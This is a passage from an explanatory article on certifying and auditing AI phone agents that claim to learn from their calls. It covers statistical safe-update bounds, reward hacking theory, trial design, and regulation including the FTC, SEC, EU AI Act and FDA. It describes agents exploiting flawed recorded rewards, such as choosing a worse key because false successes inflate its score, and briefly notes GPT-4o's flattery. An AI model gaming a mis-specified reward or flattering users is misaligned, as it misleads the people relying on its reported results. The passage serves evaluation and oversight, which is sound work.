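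Long conversations widen the margin further. If the new version is 5% more likely than the old one to make each choice in a 71-turn insurer call, the weight can reach 1.05⁷¹, or about 32. Reducing the margin to 3.9 points would then take about a million old calls, roughly a year's worth under Sierra's contract with Guardian Life.

Thomas and colleagues used a more efficient bound than Hoeffding's. Their bound caps very large weighted results and accounts for how much the results vary. It was still conservative, with no errors in 100,000 trials in one test that permitted a 5% error rate. They also offered less demanding versions based on standard statistical approximations, but called these "semi-safe" because their true error rate can exceed the permitted rate.

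Reweighting can't show how well a route works if the old agent never tried it. The method then underestimates the new version, which is safer than overestimating it. But an agent that always presses key 2 also has no recorded calls that could justify switching to key 0.

The guarantee also depends on the environment staying the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate otherwise, so an agent that passes a test on last month's calls could still fail if the menu has changed since then.

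### Repeated tests and limited updates

A 5% risk of error per update can add up to a larger risk over many updates. The original paper understated this cumulative risk, and *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected it. If the risk per update is at most δ, the proof limits the chance of at least one error over *k* updates to *k*δ, or to 1 if *k*δ is larger. At 5% per update, this limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, so it no longer guarantees anything. With an update every five hours, as at Cursor, that takes just over four days.

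Updating every five hours means 1,752 updates a year. To keep the total risk for the year at 5%, the company would have to allow each update a risk of about 0.003%. On 1,000 directly scored calls, this stricter test widens Hoeffding's margin only from 3.9 to 7.2 points. Getting enough test data is the bigger difficulty. Reusing the same calls would let later candidates adapt to them, and using fresh calls for every test would take about 1.75 million a year.

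Several methods reduce the data needed for a guarantee by restricting what the agent can change. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) covers single choices, so weights don't multiply over a long conversation. Its method calculates upper and lower limits on performance from logged data and uses them to decide when to deploy a new model. The paper proves that this procedure is safe. If a phone agent used this method to choose once between two keys, and the old agent pressed each key half the time, no weight could exceed 2. Hoeffding's margin on 1,000 calls would then be 7.7 points.

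*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts with a reference policy that the company already considers safe. It caps how much more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the reference policy, which also caps the weights. The reference policy's data are then enough to check whether the new policy stays within a chosen level of risk. The method applies to language models, where the risk might be the share of incorrect answers.

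A tighter cap makes an update easier to check but leaves less room for improvement. If an update can make any whole call at most 1.5 times as likely, an agent that pressed 0 half the time can press it at most 75% of the time after the update, even if 0 was the better key on every call.

Language models can also write rules for a separate system to test. In *InvEvolve* (2026), these are inventory rules, such as how much stock to order. The system tests them by replaying past data and deploys only those it can certify. The paper proves a limit on how far the deployed rules can fall short of the best certifiable ones. That limit includes a term for the difference between the replayed data and conditions after deployment, which more data from the same period won't remove.

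This design would suit saved phone routes because people can read them and a company can test them one at a time. However, phone calls are harder to replay than past demand for a product.

### What if the recorded reward is wrong?

All these guarantees are about the reward the learning system receives. If that reward is wrong, the proofs remain valid but may guarantee the wrong thing.

In the claims example, false successes lift key 2's recorded rate from 60% to 80%, above the 75% for key 0. UCB1 would then settle on key 2, and its average regret in recorded successes would go to zero, even though it would get 15 fewer real successes per 100 calls than with key 0. Key 2 would also pass a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, because 80% recorded success in 1,000 calls gives a lower limit of 76.1%. More calls would raise that limit towards 80%.

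How large must a recorded gain be before it proves a real one? Write *R*(A) for version A's recorded success rate and *T*(A) for its true rate. Suppose the two differ by at most *e* for every version. If the company replaces A with B, then

*T*(B) ≥ *R*(B) − *e* and *T*(A) ≤ *R*(A) + *e*.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

*T*(B) − *T*(A) ≥ *R*(B) − *R*(A) − 2*e*.

If each version's score can be off by up to *e*, only a recorded gain above 2*e* ensures a true gain, because the score may be too high for the new version and too low for the old one.

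In the claims example, *e* is 20 points, so the company would need a recorded gain of more than 40 points to prove that an agent had really improved. An agent that starts at 75% can gain at most 25, so no recorded gain could prove that it had improved. Switching from key 0 to key 2 raises the recorded rate by 5 points and lowers the true rate by 15, which is consistent with the inequality.

If more is known about the errors, a smaller recorded gain is enough. If the system sometimes records failures as successes but never the reverse, *T*(A) can't exceed *R*(A), so a recorded gain above *e* is enough. If the score is too high by exactly the same amount for both versions, the errors cancel and any recorded gain is real.

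A gain below 2*e* can also be real. In the earlier case where false successes affected both keys, the recorded rates were too high by 7.7 points for key 0 and 12.3 for key 2. The scores still ranked the keys correctly, although the 2*e* rule would require a gain of 24.6 points. The company can't prove from *e* alone that a smaller recorded gain is real, but that gain may still be good evidence if the company has other reasons to trust its scores.

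The company also has to find *e*, which it can't do from the recorded scores. It needs a random sample of calls with verified outcomes for each version. With these samples, it can compare the true success rates directly.

### Can an imperfect reward be safe to maximise?

A company may not need accurate scores, as long as a worse version never scores higher than a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible. They call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* if no such pair exists.

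Suppose the claims menu has a third option, key 9.

| Policy | Recorded success | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Always press 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Always press 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Always press 9 | 60% | 40% |
| Press 0 in 40% of calls and 9 in the rest | 66% | 54% |

If the agent has to choose one key and stick to it, this score never ranks a worse key above a better one, though it gives 2 and 9 the same rank when 9 is worse. Once the agent can mix keys, the score ranks the mixture of 0 and 9 above always pressing 2, even though always pressing 2 is better. An agent in training nearly always mixes its actions, so it can run into this kind of error.

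In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every permitted policy the same score, they must rank all those policies identically. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, and permitted policies that include an *open set*, which roughly means room to adjust each action's probability slightly in any direction.

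The score must either rank all policies correctly or rank some worse policy above a better one. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that nearly always take the same action, because both sets still contain an open set.

Limiting the agent to a fixed list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful imperfect reward then exists, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a condition they had left out. The policies must not all lie on a single line when described by how often they take each action in each situation. With only keys 0 and 2, they all lie on a line because one number, *p*, describes every policy. A score for that choice therefore ranks every pair of policies correctly, ranks every pair incorrectly, or is the same for all of them.

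The theorem may not strictly apply to a language model. Even with billions of weights, a model can't adjust every action in every possible conversation independently, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem's conclusion holds for some infinite sets without one and fails for others. They also consider their definition arguably too strict, since one tiny reversal that training would never encounter is enough to make a reward hackable. A hackable reward doesn't have to lead to hacking, and they observed in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid it with some care.

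In practice, it makes sense to seek narrower guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward and guarantees only that the repaired reward doesn't reverse the true order of two policies, the reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies in between, where an agent may well be when training stops, but it addresses what a company often most needs to know, which is whether the new version is better than the old one.

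Training in a simulator doesn't avoid the difficulty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, for large sets of policies, it is essentially unavoidable that a flawed model of the environment will rank a worse policy above a better one. It also proves that using a fixed list of policies doesn't always prevent this. However, the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping such errors small. This gives a company that trains on simulated callers a reason to keep simulated tasks short where possible and to test the trained agent on real calls.

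### Limits that don't depend on learning

Some guarantees hold even if the agent learns the wrong lesson, because ordinary software enforces them. The phone system can block calls to numbers outside an approved list, and the database can reject a claim status that arrives without a matching claim number. If the software has no route around these checks, they hold however strongly the agent's training favours breaking them.

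Writing the same rules in the agent's instructions gives much weaker protection. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports that giving an agent a company's rules about tools and data reduces violations but leaves substantial errors, and it trains a separate guard model to judge whether each tool call complies with the rules. A guard model can handle rules that are hard to write as code, such as a requirement that a caller give adequate consent, but it can make mistakes because it is a trained model. Ordinary code is better for rules that software can check exactly, such as a list of permitted numbers.

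A fixed limit can only cover what the software can observe. Code can check that the agent reported a claim number, but not whether the representative read out the right status for it.

A cap on retries similarly limits what the agent can do without guaranteeing correct answers. With at most three calls per claim, 200 claims can never produce more than 600 calls, whatever the agent learns. But suppose each call using key 2 returns the correct status 60% of the time, a wrong status that looks correct 20% of the time, and an obvious failure the remaining 20%. If the agent retries only after obvious failures, and calls are independent, retrying increases the share of claims with a correct status from 60% to 74.4%, but also increases the share with a wrong status from 20% to 24.8%. The remaining 0.8% of claims have no answer.

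A company can also limit how many callers a new version reaches. If the old version succeeds in 75% of calls and the new one handles a random 10%, the overall success rate can fall by at most 7.5 percentage points, even if the new version fails every time. This assumes only that the new version doesn't affect the other calls, for instance by writing bad notes into a shared memory.

Rollback limits how long the damage lasts. If a service receives 2,700 calls a day and sends 10% to a new version, about 270 callers are at risk when the company can detect a failure and roll back within a day. If the failure is a wrong "paid" that nobody discovers for six weeks, more than 11,000 are. An automatic expiry date would cap the exposure even if nobody notices a problem. The system would return to the old version unless the new one had passed a check of verified outcomes by that date.

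## How to check a claim that an agent improves from experience

Verified outcomes can show that a new version of an agent works well, but not that it does so because it learned from its own calls. Sierra's published test of its phone agents illustrates the difference.

### What Sierra's test measured

Sierra built a set of simulated phone menus that include many of the quirks it has met on real ones. Each task had a goal, such as reaching a person, finding a fact or carrying out an action. The agent knew the goal and the customer's details but nothing about the menu's layout. It dialled a number on the real telephone network, heard synthesised prompts, sent real key tones and waited through holds. It passed only if it achieved the goal. For example, an agent asked to find out how much an insurer covers for knee surgery had to return the right figure.

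The same agent attempted every task with and without Sierra's built-in navigation feature. Without it, the agent had only the goal and basic tools. The pass rate was 57% without the feature and 85% with it, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 49% in relative terms (85/57 = 1.49). The largest gains came on tasks that involved reaching a person. In its introduction, Sierra writes that success rates "increase by almost 50% to 85%", which readers could easily misread as an increase from 50%.

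This is good evidence that the navigation feature helps on these menus. Both configurations faced the same tasks, and Sierra knew the right answers because it had built the menus. But Sierra doesn't report how many tasks there were. With 100 tasks in each configuration, the margin of error on the gain would be about 12 points either way.

The test isn't evidence of learning, because the feature was ready before the agent made its first call. Sierra could measure learning with the same equipment. Two copies of the agent would call each simulated menu 20 times, one keeping its memory between calls and the other starting each call with its memory cleared. The difference in their performance on the twentieth call would be a fair measure of what memory adds. Rearranging the menu before the twenty-first call would show how quickly the agent gives up a route that no longer works. Sierra's post doesn't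 include a comparison like this.

It does include some results from live use. An agent that calls insurers about claims for one of Sierra's customers has a success rate of 70% overall and 94% with specific insurers. These figures measure how well the agent does now, with no earlier figure or untrained agent for comparison.

### Why a success rate can rise without learning

Sierra supplies monitors with its agents, so a customer can track how well the agents handle phone menus. Suppose the monitor shows the success rate rising from 70% to 77% over a year. The agent may have learned from its calls, but several other things could produce the same increase.

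The agent may have improved because the vendor switched to a newer base model, the general-purpose language model the agent runs on. On the WebArena tasks, a newer model without memory narrowly beat an older one with memory.

Staff may have improved the agent by hand. Sierra writes that with a real customer it starts from the initial pass rate and tries to "hillclimb with specific customer context", which means improving the agent in small steps using information specific to that customer. Sierra doesn't say how much of this work people do.

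The calls may have become easier. Suppose the insurers with a 94% success rate account for 30% of calls. For the overall rate to be 70%, the agent must succeed in about 60% of calls to the others. If the easier insurers' share of calls then grows to half, the overall rate rises to 77% even though the agent is no better with any insurer.

An agent's results can also improve because the phone menus changed. If an insurer repairs a broken option or opens a dedicated line for AI callers, every agent that calls it will do better, including one that learns nothing.

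The vendor may have changed what it counts as a success. If an agent succeeds in 70% of calls, can call up to three times about each claim, and the calls are independent, it will resolve 97% of claims (1 − 0.3³). Switching a dashboard from counting calls to counting claims would therefore raise the reported success rate by 27 percentage points, even if the agent had not improved.

People may also be doing some of the work. Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, told investors that the system consistently completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order taken by the first version of Presto's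 own technology and about 70% of those taken by a later version. A company that measures automation this way could improve its figures by hiring more people off-site.

Chance can look like learning when a vendor focuses on the phone lines with the worst results. If an agent's true success rate is always 70% on each of 100 lines, and it makes 20 calls to each in January, the worst ten lines will average a little over 50% by luck alone. In February they will return to about 70%, and any notes the agent took about them in between will appear to have worked.

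Experience can also make an agent more useful while lowering its success rate on calls. Infinitus's system answers some questions from its database instead of phoning the insurer. Suppose a clinic has 100 questions, and calls succeed 90% of the time on the 40 easy ones and 60% of the time on the 60 hard ones. An agent that phones about all of them gets 72 answers. Once the database holds correct answers to 30 of the easy questions, the agent makes only 70 calls and gets 45 answers from them, so its success rate drops from 72% to 64%. But the clinic now gets 75 answers in total, up from 72. A fair test therefore has to count every request the agent receives, including those it settles without a call.

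### A trial that isolates learning

A randomised trial rules out most of these explanations at once. A computer assigns each incoming request at random to the learning agent or to a frozen baseline, a copy of the agent that does not learn. Both copies deal with the same insurers and menu changes in the same weeks, so the insurers and menu changes cannot account for a lasting difference between the copies.

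The vendor has to treat the two copies alike in every other way. If it upgrades the base model or rewrites the instructions, it should do so for both copies or wait until the trial ends. However, if staff rewrite the instructions because of what they found in the learning agent's calls, the vendor may reasonably regard this as part of how its service learns. It can then give the edits to the learning agent alone, but it should report how many hours people spent on them, since the trial is now testing the agent and the staff together.

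A frozen baseline can make learning look better than it is, because its old notes will mislead it if the menus change, as happened to the agents on GitLab. The company can check for this by running a third copy and wiping its memory before every call. The success rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Learning agent | Frozen baseline | Memory wiped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
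| 75% | 70% | 70% | What the agent has learned since the freeze helps |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | Early lessons helped, but later calls added nothing |
| 75% | 65% | 75% | Old notes went stale, and experience is no better than a fresh start |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | The notes do more harm than good |

If the vendor also retrains the model, the third copy has to run on the original checkpoint as well, because wiping the notes doesn't undo changes to the weights. To find out whether a gain comes from the notes, the retraining or both, the company can test all four combinations of old or new weights, with or without notes.

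The trial can also test the claim that the agent improves "with every call" if the company groups the requests by how many times the agent had already called that line. If experience helps, the gap between the learning agent and the baseline should widen as the number of earlier calls grows. Comparing only the learning agent's early and late calls would be misleading, because the lines it calls most often may be easier.

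#### Checking the outcomes

Someone independent of the vendor should check the reported claim statuses against outside records, or phone the insurer and ask what the status was on the day of the original call. The checker shouldn't know which copy of the agent made each call, and needs only a large enough random sample of calls from each copy. Users' approval can't replace this check, which is partly why OpenAI's A/B test didn't reveal the flattery in GPT-4o.

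#### Familiar and unfamiliar lines

A single average can hide where an agent has improved. Suppose 80% of calls go to lines the agent has called before. If its success rate rises by 6 points on those lines and falls by 4 on new ones, the overall gain is 4 points. A clinic that always calls the same insurers would benefit, but a new customer whose insurers the agent has never dealt with would get worse results than before. The company should decide before the trial which lines count as familiar and report results for the two groups separately.

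Results on unfamiliar phone lines also show whether an agent has learned anything general. A note that the claims department opens at 9 is useful for only one line. If the agent improves on lines it has never called, it must have learned something that applies more widely, such as when to stay silent during a recorded preamble.

#### Old tasks

The learning agent and the baseline should also repeat a fixed set of old tasks every month to catch lost skills. Simulated menus like Sierra's work well for this because they stay the same and their builders know the right answers.

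Comparing results task by task makes such a test much more sensitive. Suppose the learning agent passes 255 of 300 tasks in January and 240 of the same 300 in June. If we treat the two months as separate samples, the fall from 85% to 80% could well be chance (p = 0.11). But if 20 tasks went from pass to fail and only 5 went from fail to pass, a split that uneven would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.004).

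An agent with memory can take notes on the test and do better next time just because of those notes. The company should therefore test a copy of the agent, then delete the copy and anything it wrote.

#### Harms

The trial should count wrong answers separately from missing ones. Suppose the baseline returns the correct status in 75% of calls, a wrong one in 5% and none in 20%, while the learning agent returns the correct status in 78%, a wrong one in 12% and none in 10%. The learning agent has a higher success rate, but it gives seven extra wrong answers for every three extra correct ones. If the harm from a wrong status is more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the benefit from a correct one, the clinic would be better off with the baseline.

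Other harms to count include giving a patient's details to the wrong person and tying up an insurer's staff with repeated calls. Some of these are too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. If an agent makes 1,250 calls without a privacy breach, its true breach rate could be as high as 0.24% (3/1,250, the usual approximation for the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a million calls a year would lead to 2,400 breaches. A trial with no serious incidents is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare enough to accept, and the company has to keep counting them after the trial ends.

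### How many calls the trial needs

The number of calls depends mostly on how small an improvement the trial has to detect. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of finding a difference of the chosen size if it exists (80% power). With these standards, each version of the agent needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

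calls, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 7.84 comes from the two standards, as (1.96 + 0.84)².

| Success rates to tell apart | Calls for each version | Time at 10 calls a day | Time at 2,700 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 2 months | Under a day |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 8 months | 1 day |
| 70% and 72% | 8,070 | 4.4 years | 6 days |
| 70% and 71% | 32,600 | 18 years | 24 days |

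(The times are for two versions sharing the calls equally.)

A single clinic can't realistically detect small improvements, so it has to rely on a trial by the vendor or join with other clinics. A large vendor would have enough calls within days, but it should run the trial for longer to give the agent time to learn and menus time to change. Only verified calls count toward the number needed, and each reported group needs that many. For example, detecting a 5-point gain on unfamiliar lines requires 1,250 verified calls to those lines for each version.

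A vendor that believes in its learning system will want to keep most callers off the baseline, which is possible but makes the trial longer. If only 10% of calls go to the baseline, distinguishing a 70% rate from a 75% rate takes about 7,240 calls in total, instead of 2,500 with an even split.

The vendor also has to choose the end date in advance. If it checks the results ten times and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Live dashboards make this tempting because the vendor can look every day and announce the result on a good day.

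Published results should include the number of calls and a margin of error, neither of which Jackson and colleagues give for Composer's gains.

### When both versions share a memory

The most likely way to spoil such a trial is to let the frozen baseline agent read the learning agent's notes. A vendor may keep one store of notes for each insurer and let all its agents read it. The frozen agent would then look up the latest route before each call, just as the learning agent does, and the trial would probably find no difference between them, however much the notes helped.

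Partial leaks are harder to spot. Suppose learning raises the success rate from 70% to 75%, but leaked notes raise the baseline to 73%. Detecting the remaining 2-point difference takes about 7,540 calls for each version, six times the 1,250 needed to detect a 5-point difference. With only 1,250 calls for each version, the trial would most likely show no clear effect from learning.

Data can also leak from the baseline to the learning agent. If the baseline's calls add notes to the learning agent's memory or go into its training data, the learning agent benefits from calls it didn't make. The simplest protection is to give each version its own memory and keep the baseline's calls out of the next training run.

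With separate stores, the learning agent learns from only half of the calls, so it improves more slowly than it would in normal service. The trial may therefore understate how much the agent would improve if it learned from every call. Giving the learning agent a larger share of the calls reduces this problem but, as with the 10% baseline, requires more calls overall.

Another approach is to assign whole clinics to one version or the other. This also stops staff from saving difficult claims for the copy they trust more. But calls from the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so each one adds less information. Suppose each clinic makes 50 calls and 2% of the variation in results comes from differences between clinics. The required number of calls is then multiplied by

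1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98.

The trial would need about 2,480 calls for each version, or 50 clinics, instead of 1,250 calls.

A trial with one learning agent might happen to test a lucky one, because early luck can shape an agent's notes. If each of the 50 clinics has its own memory, the company can also report how much performance varies among them and how many end up worse than the baseline.

The learning agents can affect the frozen agents even when their memories are separate. If the learning agents all move their calls to 8:05, the queue later in the morning gets shorter, and the frozen agents benefit. The company can check for this by seeing whether the frozen agents' hold times changed after the trial began.

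### What an auditor would ask to see

Many buyers can't run a trial, and some vendors will already have run one. An auditor would then need enough records to rebuild the result without relying on the vendor's summary:

- **Changes to the agent.** A dated history of every base model, checkpoint, set of instructions and routing rule, including who or what made each change. Without it, nobody can separate learning from an upgrade.
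- **Memory.** Saved copies of the notes at regular intervals, along with edits and deletions. These would show whether a note existed before the call it supposedly improved.
- **Individual calls.** For each request, the version that handled it, the line, the time, the notes it retrieved, the keys it pressed, the recorded reward and the verified outcome if there is one.
- **Assignment.** The list that allocated requests to versions, and proof that the vendor produced it before the calls took place.
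- **Excluded calls.** Every request the vendor left out, with the reason. Dropping calls that ended early could raise the success rate by several points.
- **Definitions of success.** Each definition the vendor has used and the date it changed, with the old calls rescored under the new definition.
- **Human help.** Every point at which a person took over, corrected an answer or edited a note, wherever that person worked and whoever employed them.
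- **Abandoned tests.** Trials that ended early or found nothing, because a vendor that runs 20 trials of a useless feature can expect one to look significant.
- **Incidents.** Complaints, rollbacks and errors that came to light later, each traced to the version responsible.

The auditor should also check some of the underlying facts. Presto gave investors success rates it had received from a supplier, and the SEC found that Presto hadn't verified them independently. For a phone agent, the auditor could check a random sample of recorded successes with the insurers.

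Tracing a few individual lessons also helps. If the vendor claims that its agent learned to press 0 for an insurer, the records should show the calls that suggested this, the note or checkpoint that followed, and a later change in the key the agent pressed. This wouldn't prove that learning raised the overall success rate, but a vendor that can't produce one complete example has a weak case. Many of these records contain patients' details, so the auditor may have to work with redacted copies or on the vendor's own systems.

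### What regulators require

In the United States, companies must have evidence for an advertising claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, applies this rule to any objective claim about a product, whether stated or implied. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have at least that level of proof (FTC, 1984). Otherwise, it needs a "reasonable basis". How much evidence this takes depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable.

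Gathering evidence later doesn't excuse a company for making a claim without any. The FTC may still consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

The claim that an agent "improves with every call" seems objective, because a trial could disprove it. A vendor might reply that buyers take it as a general boast. It seems more reasonable to hold a large vendor to the stricter reading, since it could run a trial in a few weeks at modest cost.

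Air AI sold a phone agent that it advertised as having "infinite memory" and "constantly learning". In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the FTC called the company's sweeping claims about the technology overblown. It alleged that the agent often couldn't place calls to businesses or take down email addresses, and that customers had to write out answers to every potential question in advance. In March 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement that would ban Air AI from selling business opportunities. It included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators would pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. The case was mainly about promised earnings and refunds, so it doesn't establish how much evidence a company needs before it can advertise an agent as learning.

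Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, according to Goodman and Metrey (2025) in *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that the tool's accuracy outside academic writing was about 53%. In its case against the company, the FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model to classify only academic text effectively but marketed the tool for general use. A similar problem would arise if a phone agent had improved only on familiar phone lines and its vendor advertised the gain to customers who call other lines.

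Under the final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, Workado can make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence and file compliance reports for four years.

#### Claims to investors

Companies that raise money from investors face a separate rule against misleading them about anything important. The SEC found that Presto had broken this rule, and noted that a violation requires only negligence, not intent to deceive. Several Presto executives had warned colleagues that the company's terminology could mislead people. One objected in October 2022 to using "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody supervised the system.

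Presto also had no formal process for checking its SEC filings, so nobody was formally responsible for their accuracy. It settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but imposed no fine, after considering its poor finances and its corrections. The case concerned who did the work rather than whether a system learned, but a misleading graph of an agent's improvement could raise the same legal issue.

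#### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act directly addresses continued learning, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* gives the example of a screening tool that learns only from the candidates it advanced. The tool gets no data on whether the people it rejected would have done well, just as the claims agent gets no data on a key it has stopped pressing.

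A high-risk system must pass an assessment before it goes on the market, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment don't count as substantial. Other changes that result from learning may require a new assessment.

Neither article constrains most companies in practice yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that oversee assessments. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

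Even then, these rules won't cover many phone agents. The National Law Review's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that only asks insurers about claims probably isn't high-risk, but one that screens job applicants by phone might well be. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release. The law firm Steptoe reports that the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

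#### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the changes it plans to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they are likely to have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying for approval each time.

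An agent that asks about claims is not a medical device, so its vendor doesn't need such a plan, but a clinic could still put one in its contract. The plan might let the agent update its notes on opening hours and menu routes without approval, require a trial against a frozen baseline before any retrained model takes more than 10% of calls, and forbid the agent from changing how it verifies a patient's identity.
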